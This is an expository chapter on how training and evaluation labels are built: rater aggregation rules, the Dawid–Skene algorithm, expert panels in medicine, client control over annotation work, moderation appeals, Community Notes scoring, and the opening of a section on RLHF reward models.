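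### Answers computed from the policy

*InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of how well language models decide insurance claims, bases its correct answers on policies and laws rather than past payments. Claims experts and language models broke the policies and laws down into small rules, each of which is true or false in a given case. One such rule might be that the customer truthfully disclosed an illness. The experts also wrote the logic that uses these judgments to decide whether the insurer must pay, and a calculation then gives the amount. The answer to each rule was chosen first, and a language model then wrote the claim files to match.

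Suppose a health policy covers 80 percent of a bill after the first $500. On a bill of $5,500, the insurer owes 0.8 × 5,000 = $4,000. If the patient needed money quickly and accepted $3,000, a model trained on settlements would learn to predict $3,000, which a benchmark of this kind would mark wrong.

The benchmark contains 3,780 car, property and health claims. Four claims experts checked about a tenth of the case families without seeing the answers and agreed with 96 percent of the amounts. The six language models got both the decision and the amount right in 48 to 73 percent of cases. The highest accuracy on individual rules was 95 percent, but no model got every rule right in more than 37 percent of cases. Researchers can trace each mistake to a particular rule or calculation, which they could not do with a settlement figure alone.

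Insurers keep some power under this method because they write the policies. If a policy excludes a common illness, the correct answer is to pay nothing, however unfair the exclusion. The method works best where the policy specifies how to calculate the payment. A policy can set the share of a hospital bill that the insurer must cover, but it has no formula for valuing a driver's neck pain.

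## How votes, averages and expert panels combine raters

When no formula gives the answer, a dataset's makers can ask several people for ratings and combine them using an aggregation rule. Different rules can produce different labels from the same ratings.

### Five ratings, several labels

Suppose five people rate a comment from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very offensive), and a website removes comments that score 2 or more. Raters A, B and C give the comment a 1, while D and E give it a 4.

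| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Three of the five scores are below 2 | Keep |
| Median | The middle score is 1 | Keep |
| Mean | (1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 2.2 | Remove |
| Any rater | At least one score is 2 or more | Remove |

The mean reflects how strongly raters feel, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. If D and E thought the comment deserved a 3 and rated it that way, the mean would be 1.8 and the comment would stay up. They can get it removed by both rating it 4 instead. Under majority vote, they would gain nothing by exaggerating.

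Reliability weighting gives more influence to raters who have done well on test questions. One common weight is the logarithm of the odds that a rater is right. If D and E got 90 percent of the test questions right, each has a weight of 2.2, and if the others got 60 percent right, each has a weight of 0.4. Their two votes to remove the comment then outweigh the other three votes to keep it by 4.4 to 1.2. If the test scores were reversed, the comment would stay. The label therefore depends partly on what the person who wrote the test questions found offensive.

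In a panel discussion, D might explain that one word is a slur the others had never heard, and all five might settle on a 4. Or D and E might give in because they are outnumbered. The dataset would record a unanimous answer in both cases.

### How the Dawid–Skene algorithm scores raters

Test questions require someone who already knows the answers. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each rater's reliability without them. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, used the method and sets out its steps roughly as follows:

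1. Guess the correct label for each item from the raters' answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate how often each rater makes each kind of error.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate how likely each label is, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the five raters judge ten comments. All of them flag three open threats, and none of them flags four friendly remarks. The other three are coded insults. D and E recognise and flag all of them, but A, B and C see nothing wrong with them.

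The majority vote labels the three threats offensive and the other seven comments harmless. Every rater flagged all three threats. A, B and C flagged none of the harmless comments, while D and E each flagged three. With so few comments, it is sensible to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary error to each count, so that no rate is exactly 0 or 1. Every rater then has a 4/5 chance of flagging an offensive comment. The chance of flagging a harmless one is 1/9 for A, B and C, and 4/9 for D and E.

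Each coded insult has three votes of "harmless" and two of "offensive". The algorithm compares how well the two possible labels explain those votes, starting from the 30 percent of comments that it currently counts as offensive:

- If the comment is offensive: 0.3 × (1/5)³ × (4/5)² = 0.00154
- If it is harmless: 0.7 × (8/9)³ × (4/9)² = 0.0971

The probability that the comment is offensive is 0.00154 / (0.00154 + 0.0971), or about 1.6 percent. Further rounds raise it only to just under 2 percent, so the algorithm classifies the comment as almost certainly harmless, even though two of the five raters flagged it every time.

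The algorithm also gives D and E lower scores as raters. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes the usual score, which averages a rater's accuracy over the possible true labels. A, B and C score 0.84, while D and E score 0.68, although they applied their own standard without error. A project that dropped its lowest-scoring raters would lose D and E, the only two who understood the insults.

If the project had hired three people who think like D and two who think like A, the same calculation would give the coded insults a probability of more than 98 percent of being offensive. The two raters like A would then appear to miss half of all offensive comments. These results would change only because the project hired a different mix of raters, without anyone changing their opinion.

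This happens because the method assumes that each item has one true answer, and that the raters' errors are independent once that answer is known. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) expresses the second assumption as a formula: the probability of two raters' labels, given the truth, is the product of their separate probabilities. In the example, D and E both flagged the same three of the seven "harmless" comments. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would both have flagged a given comment about 18 percent of the time, or one or two of the seven.

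Comparing the raters in pairs could have revealed this pattern. It suggests that D and E shared a reason, but it doesn't show whether the reason was a good one. They might both have recognized a slur or misread the same instruction.

Simple agreement scores can similarly make a single careful rater look unreliable. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) points out that this happens when the rater shares items with five others, three of them unreliable. One remedy is to start the algorithm from trusted labels, as the GitHub study did with 400 human annotations. This would help the careful rater, but it would help D and E only if the person who wrote the trusted labels recognised coded insults.

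### When there is one answer to recover

Combining raters can work very well when a question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on their opinions. If five people are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority is right 94 percent of the time.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the rules using simulated workers and known right answers. Two of the twelve workers were adversarial, meaning they did worse than chance. With five ratings per item, majority vote recovered the right label 87.3 percent of the time, reliability weighting 88.1 percent and Dawid–Skene 94.4 percent. When mediocre workers replaced the two adversarial ones, Dawid–Skene's lead shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points, and reliability weighting did no better than majority vote.

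Dawid–Skene's lead over majority vote grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when workers made more errors on one category than on the other. It estimates each worker's error rate separately for each category, which a vote count cannot do. The same feature lowered the scores of D and E, but in the simulation it corrected real mistakes because every item had a right answer.

Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, recommends these methods for factual questions, such as whether a bill passed, but warns that for questions of tone or toxicity, a single label favours whichever group dominates the pool of raters.

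It can be hard to tell which kind of question a dataset's raters are answering. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* points out that people decide this circularly, taking disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then using its subjectivity to explain the disagreement. It is probably better to ask, as with the mushrooms and the skin lesions, whether anything other than another opinion could settle the matter. The person in a *DAiSEE* clip might know whether they were bored, but raters who see only a face could all misread it in the same way.

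### Whose judgments the majority drops

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) compared each rater's answers with the majority labels on eight tasks from three datasets, to see how well those labels represent the people who produced them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When raters judged whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of the 82 scored below 0.3. In a sentiment dataset, about a third of the 1,481 raters also had very low agreement with the majority.

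Low scores could also come from careless raters, so Prabhakaran and colleagues looked for differences between groups in the sentiment data. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not statistically significant. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. The test also seems to use about 2,390 observations for 1,481 people, so the reported p-value of 0.03 may overstate the evidence. The result for individuals is more convincing, although it does not show how many of the poorly represented raters had a different view and how many were careless.

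*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that aggregated labels misrepresent a population even when the raters are a fair sample of it, especially if only a few people rate each item. Suppose 20 percent of the public would find a certain comment offensive, and a website draws five raters at random. There is about a 6 percent chance that a majority of the five would find the comment offensive, and a 33 percent chance that none of them would. Some crowdsourcing projects also set no limit on how many items one person may rate, so their labels may mostly reflect the views of a few prolific workers.

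Disagreement also limits how well any model can do, since a website must either keep a comment or remove it. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated this limit by using repeat ratings of the same comment by the same person to separate lasting opinions from slips. In one closely contested group of comments, people contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time. If someone departs from their usual answer with probability p, two of their answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which makes p about 0.18. A recorded split of 60 to 40 then implies a split of about 65 to 35 in lasting opinions, because slips make recorded splits more even.

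Gordon and colleagues then scored models against each rater's lasting opinion instead of the majority label. A toxic comment detector's score fell from 0.973 to 0.726, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. An imaginary model that always matched the majority would score only 0.734, so there was almost no room for improvement on this measure. That model would also catch only 49 percent of individual judgments that a comment was toxic, because the majority disagreed with the rest.

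The same imaginary model would agree with 99.7 percent of individual opinions about which meaning of a word a sentence used, 91.1 percent about what an everyday photograph showed, and 62.6 percent about the credibility of news articles. These numbers depend on how the researchers estimate slips. A second method raised the toxicity limit from 0.734 to 0.806, which is still far from perfect.

Kang and Mussmann (2026) defend a more favourable view of such models in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*. They weight each mistake by the margin of the raters' vote, so an error on a comment with a 10–0 vote counts about seven times as much as one on a comment with a 6–4 vote. One toxicity model's error rate was 5.3 percent unweighted and 1.8 percent weighted, which means that most of its errors were on contested comments.

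This is reassuring if a narrow vote means the decision hardly matters. But a 6–4 vote could also mean that four people saw a serious insult that the other six did not recognise. The weighting would then discount the mistakes those four care about most.

Researchers need many ratings of the same item to find out which groups lose these votes. Lora Aroyo and colleagues released the DICES datasets for this purpose in 2023. In one of them, more than 100 American raters judged the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. With only three or five raters per conversation, a comparison between older and younger women, for example, would usually have nobody in one of the groups.

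*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) looked for rules that describe what different demographic groups consider unsafe. For most groups, it found rules that picked out examples the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. These rules captured less of the disagreement for white raters, women, Generation Z and people with college degrees. Those groups were the largest in their categories, so the majority's rules already covered much of what they thought.

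The paper suggests adding the missing rules to the majority's. However, its rules can only make an example look less safe, so the change would help a group whose complaints the majority overlooks, but not a group whose ordinary slang the majority wrongly flags.

Political images raise the same problem. Sirotkina trained a model on about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 images by 5,575 American adults, then used it to predict how different groups would react to photographs from an earlier study of protests. The model predicted more favourable reactions from Republicans and conservatives to the photographs that had scored higher for perceived violence. These reactions were predicted rather than surveyed, but they suggest that a single score for violence may hide a political divide.

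### Voting against discussion in medicine

Combining doctors' labels can also hide disagreement, because many medical scales depend on judgment. In *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, 228 anesthesiologists graded how fit 20 imaginary patients were for surgery, and the most common grade for each patient became the standard for testing AI models. In seven of the 20 cases, fewer than 55 percent of the doctors had chosen that grade. A model that gave the second most common grade would be wrong by this standard, even if nearly half of the specialists agreed with it.

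Many medical datasets use discussion instead of a vote. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared the two for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale, first alone and then in discussion until they agreed. The agreed grade differed from their majority vote for 113 photographs and was more severe for 97 of these. The panel found moderate or worse disease in 210 photographs, 25 of which the vote had missed.

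Some of the improvement probably came from evidence that a doctor who overlooked it can see once someone points it out. Krause and colleagues also compared the panel's grades with the majority vote of three other eye doctors and looked for the cause of each of the 193 differences. In 69 cases the doctors had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 39 involved artifacts, such as dust on the lens that resembled disease.

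Other disagreements were about the threshold for referral. Some specialists recommended a referral if there were fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina (a disc diameter is the width of the optic nerve head), but the limit in the standard protocol was one. The panel adopted the standard limit for the photographs used to test the model and kept the wider limit for those used to tune it. Although both sets have agreed labels, the same eye could be labelled as needing a referral in the tuning set but not in the test set.

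The study cannot show that discussion came closer to the truth than voting did, because it measured the vote against the panel's own final answer. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) avoided part of this problem by having two separate panels of three radiologists examine each of 1,100 chest X-rays. The table shows how well the two panels agreed under each rule, where 0 means no reliable agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

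| Finding | One reader from each panel | Majority vote | Any reader | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

No rule is best for every type of finding. Fractures are easy to miss but easy to confirm, so counting a fracture whenever any reader saw it worked as well as discussion and took less time. The same rule did badly for cloudy areas, where readers saw the same patch but disagreed about what it was. Discussion helped most with fluid in the lungs, where it was hard to decide how much was enough to count. For nodules, discussion led to slightly less agreement than a vote did, because one panel kept choosing a "hedge"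 answer that the analysis counted as a finding.

Agreement between panels is still weaker evidence than a CT scan, which the study did not have, because two panels with the same training could make the same mistake.

### Evidence or seniority

Discussion is supposed to help a panel settle on the answer with the best evidence, and sometimes it does. In one of Duggan's cases, most of a panel thought a patient's heart was a normal size until the lone dissenter measured its width against the chest and persuaded them. In another case, the two panels discussed the same possible collapsed lung and reached opposite conclusions, so discussion had led at least one of them to the wrong answer.

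*Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) examines how such agreements come about. In a trial session, three sleep technologists met in person to discuss recordings of brain activity during sleep. The discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant member or the one who seemed most expert, and a video call had similar problems. For the main study, the researchers therefore moved the discussion online, hid everyone's identity and required each person to cite a rule from the official guidelines.

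Twelve panels of three technologists classified 10,349 half-minute stretches of sleep. At least one member disagreed in 4,543 cases, and 1,667 of these (37 percent) remained unresolved after three rounds. The subject of a disagreement best predicted whether it would remain unresolved. Panels were much more likely to stay divided if they disputed whether slow brain waves were present, and less likely if they disputed whether the patient had made a major body movement, perhaps because a movement is easier to verify.

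The odds that a dispute would remain unresolved were also about 80 percent higher when members differed in experience, and about 60 percent lower when they differed in credentials. Members couldn't see who was who, so they weren't knowingly deferring to better-qualified colleagues. Perhaps the less qualified members were less sure of themselves, or the better-qualified ones cited the guidelines more persuasively.

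Panel members can still feel social pressure when names are hidden. The screen showed how many members had voted for each sleep stage, so anyone who voted alone could see that they had. One participant reported, "Sometimes I still disagreed. Other times I changed my perspective." If a dataset keeps only the final answer, its users cannot tell whether a panel member was persuaded or gave in.

Better information might prevent some disputes, but perhaps not many. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) studied doctors' disagreements in a test of medical AI. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect on disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but explained only about 3 percent of the variation.

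In some datasets, a senior grader settles disagreements. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) had two specialists grade each image up to three times, and if they still disagreed, a more senior specialist chose the grade independently. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, a study in Egypt, three doctors graded each photograph, and unless all three agreed, one of two consultants with at least 14 years of experience decided. A consultant could therefore overrule two doctors who agreed. For the disputed photographs, a model trained on these grades would learn only the two consultants' judgment.

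## How rulebooks, clients and appeals fix labels

A rulebook can settle a disagreement before anyone looks at the item, whereas a senior grader settles it afterward. Suppose a website's policy bans insults only if they name a person. Five raters who follow the policy will all mark an insult to a whole town as allowed, even if three of them find it offensive. The dataset will record a unanimous answer that was decided by whoever wrote the policy.

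### The client has the final say

Companies that need labelled data often pay an outside firm to produce it. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied two such firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They observed the work for several weeks and conducted 24 interviews with managers, engineers and annotators (the workers who apply the labels).

In one project, annotators in Sofia labelled photographs of damaged cars for a Spanish client that seemed to be developing an app for insurers. The client supplied step-by-step instructions and its own software. Annotators chose the damaged part from a fixed list, outlined the damage and graded its severity. If their answers differed visibly, a manager called them into the office to agree on an approach. The firm's founder said that two people can interpret the same thing differently and that the aim was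 "the standardization of everyone's understanding". If insurers use the app, a software company's severity scale will shape a claim before the driver and the insurer start to bargain.

Another client wanted photographs of faces labeled by sex, age and ethnicity. It listed seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". The list had no entry for people from the Middle East, although almost all the firm's workers were refugees from there. The annotators still told the researchers that the task was easy, and the annotator who managed the project said nobody had asked a question about it. Agreement can therefore come from workers seeing a client's categories as obvious, as well as from pressure.

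Annotators at the Buenos Aires firm took questions to a reviewer, then a team leader, then a quality analyst and finally the client. One reviewer recalled being certain of an interpretation until the client rejected it, then concluding that "I had been wrong all along". People at both firms defined quality as doing what the client expects. The firms did not document most of these decisions, so later users of the dataset cannot tell an annotator's judgment from a client's correction.

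The client's wishes mattered even when the client hadn't stated them. A potential client asked the Buenos Aires firm to count the vehicles in video from a petrol station but didn't specify the categories. The team had to decide whether to count an SUV as a car, and the quality analyst described trying to guess what the client would value most.

### When disagreement costs money

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied workers with less security. They analysed 210 sets of instructions and carried out 55 interviews, mostly with people in Venezuela who found work through three online platforms. (The title borrows Michel Foucault's term for a network of rules, practices and objects through which power operates.)

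One set of instructions included the warning "Judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid." The workers earned about $20 a week on average, at a time when they put the Venezuelan minimum wage at about $1 a month. The platforms paid workers only after they had earned a minimum of $5 to $12, and workers lost the money if they were banned before reaching it. Suppose a worker has earned $4 and the next item pays 2 cents. If an honest answer adds a 1 percent chance of a ban, the expected loss from the unpaid balance is 4 cents, twice what the item pays.

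The client's answer could differ from the worker's. One worker told Miceli and Posada that a client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would interpret it differently. Many tasks defined hate speech by the groups that American law protects. In a task about racist images, workers were instructed not to count a kind of content that the researchers considered clearly antisemitic.

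An engineer at a German company that buys labelled data said, "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." This defines noise as departure from the guidelines rather than error around a correct answer, so a worker who recognises an insult that the guidelines overlook is adding noise.

Suppose four of five workers consider a remark hateful, but it is not hateful under the client's rule, and all five give the client's answer. The dataset records a 5–0 vote for a label that four of them reject. A majority vote of their honest opinions would have produced the opposite label. Keeping every rater's answer would not help here, because the workers never recorded their disagreement. The Dawid–Skene algorithm would have no basis for rating any of them as unreliable, because their recorded answers all agree.

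Workers also share guides in Spanish that translate the instructions and suggest ways to avoid a ban. The guides probably prevent many real mistakes, since most of the workers read little English. But people who use the same guide may make the same errors, and algorithms that assume independent errors will give their agreement too much weight.

Neither study measured how many labels changed because of client control. Miceli and Posada found many of their interviewees through online workers' groups and personal referrals, so workers outside those circles may behave differently. Researchers could estimate the effect by having the same people label the same items twice, once under threat of a ban and once with guaranteed pay.

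### What a review of 346 papers adds

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) argues that such problems occur throughout the field. It draws on 346 papers, screened from 30,897 published at seven computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. It concludes that dataset makers treat human disagreement as noise, that the threat of non-payment makes workers guess what the client wants, and that majority voting is "a primary site of demographic discrimination".

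Of the 346 papers in the review, about 73 percent focus on the Global North. Only 35, or about 10 percent, focus on the Global South, where much of the outsourced work takes place.

However, several of the review's claims go further than its evidence. Munir and colleagues list 21 papers under the heading on majority voting but cite only two of them for the claim that consensus typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. When Prabhakaran and colleagues compared raters with majority labels (see the previous section), they found a small racial gap and no significant difference by gender. The review cites three papers for its claim about non-payment. All of these papers may be sound, but the review does not describe assessing the quality of the studies it includes, so readers cannot tell how much weight each one deserves.

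Munir and colleagues also cite a study in which altering the make-up of a hypothetical jury changed 14 percent of decisions about toxic comments. They infer that truth is "functionally a product of who is invited to the table". But the other 86 percent of decisions stayed the same, which suggests that the choice of jury makes no difference for most comments, though it matters a great deal for some.

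One of the review's figures seems to be wrong. The review cites *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) for the claim that 42 percent of experiments exclude minorities while preparing their data. The paper's text reports instead that, of 59 papers that used a dataset on reoffending and explained how they handled race, 38 dropped the smaller racial groups and 20 merged groups together. These practices are a real problem, but they are not evidence about annotation, because the paper examines how fairness researchers use existing tables of data.

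The mix of papers also limits what the review can show about technical research. More than half (187) come from two conferences on human–computer interaction, and only 55 come from the two on machine learning and language technology, partly because the review applied a stricter filter to one of them. The review concludes that technical work supplies ways to calculate agreement, while ways to preserve people's voices consistently come from sociology and the humanities. Yet it cites the DICES datasets, which keep each rater's answers separate and appeared at one of the machine-learning conferences.

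### How a post becomes a label

In content moderation, unlike in most annotation projects, the person who posted something can challenge its label. The early steps are similar. Miceli and Posada describe how the Buenos Aires firm's largest client moderates what users post on its online marketplaces. The client provides handbooks with each marketplace's terms and conditions and examples of violations. A model flags posts that seem to break the rules, and workers use the handbooks to confirm or correct each flag. Reviewers and quality analysts then check the workers.

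If the client trains the next version of the model on these corrected flags, that version will learn the handbook as the workers understood it, but not the violations the current model missed, because nobody looked at those posts.

An appeal can change the label again. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews social media platforms' decisions under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a Czech photographer who posted an artistic nude on Facebook with the nipples blurred, in line with the platform's rules. Facebook removed the picture, and the photographer complained to the Centre in December 2025. The Centre decided that Facebook should restore the picture but show it only to adults, and Facebook's owner, Meta, did so in March 2026. A training set from January would have recorded the photograph as a violation, while one from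 April might record the same photograph as acceptable for adults.

Many disagreements never involve a user appeal. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities over five years. The volunteer moderators disputed one in seven cases among themselves, often over behaviour such as trolling, where the user's intention was hard to judge. This figure does not depend on which users chose to complain, but it measures disagreement, not error. It may also be too low, since moderators who disagree with a colleague but don't act on it probably leave no trace in the log.

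### Why reversal rates are not error rates

Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content in 2,907 disputes and overturned the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59 percent. The rate varied with the type of dispute:

| What the user challenged | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Content that the platform left up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Content that the platform removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
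| Suspension of an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

These percentages cover only appealed decisions, so they do not mean that platforms get more than half of all their decisions wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 10,000 of the removals, and a perfectly accurate reviewer reverses 6,000. The reversal rate is 60 percent, but the error rate depends on what share of users with valid complaints appealed, which the appeals file does not show. If all of them appealed, the platform made 6,000 mistakes, an error rate of 0.6 percent. If only 3 percent appealed, it made 200,000 mistakes, an error rate of 20 percent.

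A random audit could tell these apart. If experts checked 1,000 removals chosen at random and found 50 mistakes, the error rate would be about 5 percent, give or take 1.4 percentage points. They would still be measuring errors against the platform's rules. The Centre similarly checks whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, including exceptions that refer to human rights.

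The overall rate also depends on the kind of case people bring. About half of the Centre's reviewed decisions (1,433) concerned hate speech that a platform had left up, and the Centre overturned 70 percent of these, compared with 48 percent of all its other reviewed decisions. If campaign groups had submitted fewer hate speech cases, the overall rate would have been lower even if the platforms had behaved the same way.

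Another 7,378 disputes ended in a "default decision" for the user because the platform did not send the content. Adding these to the reversals would raise the rate from 59 to 88 percent. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) counted default decisions when it reported that more than three-quarters of the centre's first 1,500 or so decisions had gone against the platforms. Comparing that figure with the later 59 percent, which excludes them, might lead someone to conclude wrongly that the platforms had improved.

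Default decisions would make especially poor training labels because they depend on who complained and can be issued without anyone at the Centre seeing the post. A default decision implies that the post was acceptable if the user complained about its removal, and that it broke the rules if the user complained that it was still up.

Meta's Oversight Board has an even more selective sample because it chooses its own cases. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) explains that it selected cases on voter fraud, misinformation and political satire as part of a focus on elections. Selecting a case can also change its outcome. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* has a category of "summary" decisions for posts on which Meta changed its mind after the Board selected them. A reversal rate from such cases would be weak evidence about Meta's ordinary decisions.

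The Board's decisions bind Meta, and the Board also recommends changes to the rules. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). When a company relaxes a rule, its old removals stay in the records as violations. Two identical posts can then have opposite labels, each correct when a moderator applied it.

### How Community Notes scores agreement

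Some platforms now leave part of this work to their users. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in favour of notes written by users. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) reports that the Oversight Board called the decision hasty. Meta modelled its system on the social network X's Community Notes. Volunteers on X write short notes that add context to a post, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's algorithm favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, which researchers call bridging.

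*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) sets out the core equation, which predicts the rating that rater u will give to note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The overall mean, μ, reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes the rater intercept, i_u, as the rater's leniency. The note intercept, i_n, is the helpfulness that remains after allowing for the raters' leniency and viewpoints. The viewpoint factors, f_u and f_n, place the rater and the note on a scale that the algorithm infers from the pattern of ratings. If both factors have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating.

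The algorithm chooses values that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty has a weight of 0.15 for the intercepts and only 0.03 for the viewpoint factors, so explaining a good rating by a shared viewpoint adds a smaller penalty than explaining it by the quality of the note. Only the note intercept then determines the note's status. A note with an intercept of at least 0.40 appears under the post, a note at −0.08 or below is labeled "Currently Rated Not Helpful", and anything in between gets "Needs More Ratings".

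Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and they belong to two opposed camps with viewpoint factors of 1 and −1. In this simplified version, the algorithm chooses i_n and f_n to minimise the average squared error plus 0.15 × i_n² + 0.03 × f_n². Four notes would get these scores:

| Ratings | Helpful overall | i_n | f_n | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 in each camp find it helpful | 70% | 0.43 | 0 | Yes |
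| All 10 in one camp do, none of 10 in the other | 50% | 0.26 | 0.49 | No |
| All 90 in one camp do, none of 10 in the other | 90% | 0.24 | 0.53 | No |
| All 1,000 in one camp do, nobody else rates it | 100% | 0.13 | 0.65 | No |

A simple majority vote would publish the notes with 90 and 100 percent approval, but the algorithm attributes most of their support to the raters' viewpoints. Another thousand approvals from the same camp would not change the score of 0.13, so the method resists campaigns by one side.

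*Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the threshold as a guarantee of sufficiently high predicted ratings from both camps. In the simplified version, that is only roughly true. If the camps are the same size and one approves of a note unanimously, the note reaches 0.40 with the support of just 32 percent of the other. (X's full system includes other scoring models, which might stop such a note.)

The method also protects people only along the line of disagreement it measures. *Two Fault Lines* notes that X gives each rater a single viewpoint number to avoid fitting accidental patterns in the data. Suppose each camp is 80 percent young people who like a note and 20 percent older people who find it insulting. The note then has 80 percent approval in both camps and an intercept of 0.52, so it appears even though no older rater supports it.

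*Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, cites earlier research suggesting that only about 10 percent of all notes reach the threshold and get published. That figure doesn't show how many useful notes stay hidden. If 30 of every 100 notes are useful and 9 of those are published, 70 percent of useful notes stay hidden. If only 12 are useful and 9 of those are published, 25 percent stay hidden. Finding the real share would require independent judges to rate a random sample of hidden notes, and they might disagree about the same notes that divided the original raters. Voting also takes time, so some useful notes may appear only after most readers have seen the post.

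Anyone training a model on these outcomes should keep the three statuses separate. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that X does not publicly display any note scoring below 0.40. Labelling all of these notes "unhelpful" would group accurate notes that divide the camps with false notes that both camps reject.

Unlike most settlement files, Community Notes lets outsiders reconstruct its labels. X publishes the ratings and the algorithm, and *Request a Note* (2025) used them to reproduce the status of 99.7 percent of notes. A researcher who prefers a different threshold can recalculate the labels with it.

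### The case for central rules

Community Notes has central rules too. Users supply the ratings, but X chose the penalties, the single viewpoint scale and the threshold for how much agreement is enough. With a threshold of 0.25, the note that split the two camps evenly would have appeared.

The simplest reason to let an institution decide such things is consistency. Two people who post the same photograph should get the same result, whichever moderator reviews it. Workers can benefit too. Miceli and colleagues, who accept that standards are not harmful in themselves, found that annotators tended to feel overwhelmed without clear guidelines. But a rulebook does not guarantee consistent decisions. When users challenged hate speech decisions, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 45 percent of the removals it reviewed and 70 percent of the decisions to leave a post up, even though it was applying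 the platforms' own policies.

Written rules also make decisions easier to challenge. The Czech photographer could point to a rule about nudity and show that the picture complied. If moderators had voted on whether they liked the photograph, an appeal body could only have substituted its own taste. Recording the rule behind each label also makes the label easier to correct when the rule changes.

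Finally, rules can protect unpopular people from a crowd. Alipour and colleagues list brigading, in which a group floods a community, among the problems that Reddit's moderators often dispute. If the moderators apply the written rule, a thousand hostile visitors can't turn a permitted post into a violation by outvoting a hundred regular members. Community Notes offers similar protection without a rule about content, but only if the visitors share a viewpoint that its scale can detect.

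These arguments are stronger for public moderation than for private annotation. Facebook's users can read its policies and appeal. The Venezuelan workers had no way to send comments to the clients who wrote their instructions, and people who appear in a dataset may never learn which categories a client used. The client in the car damage project would not let the researchers publish its labels because it considered them a strategic advantage. Miceli and colleagues recommend that datasets come with a record of whose product the labels serve, who chose the categories, who resolved disagreements and who decided that a label was correct. This record would show later users whose rules they were teaching a model to follow, though it would not make a bad rule fair.

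## How a reward model combines conflicting preferences

Developers of language models can rarely use written rules to decide which of two acceptable chatbot answers is better, so they show people two answers to the same question and ask which one they prefer. The developers then have to combine these choices into a single standard for the model, even though the people choosing often disagree.

### From choices to scores

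The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes pairs of answers, and raters pick the better answer in each pair. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and outputs a score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour.

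Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of answers a and b, the probability that a rater prefers a is

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

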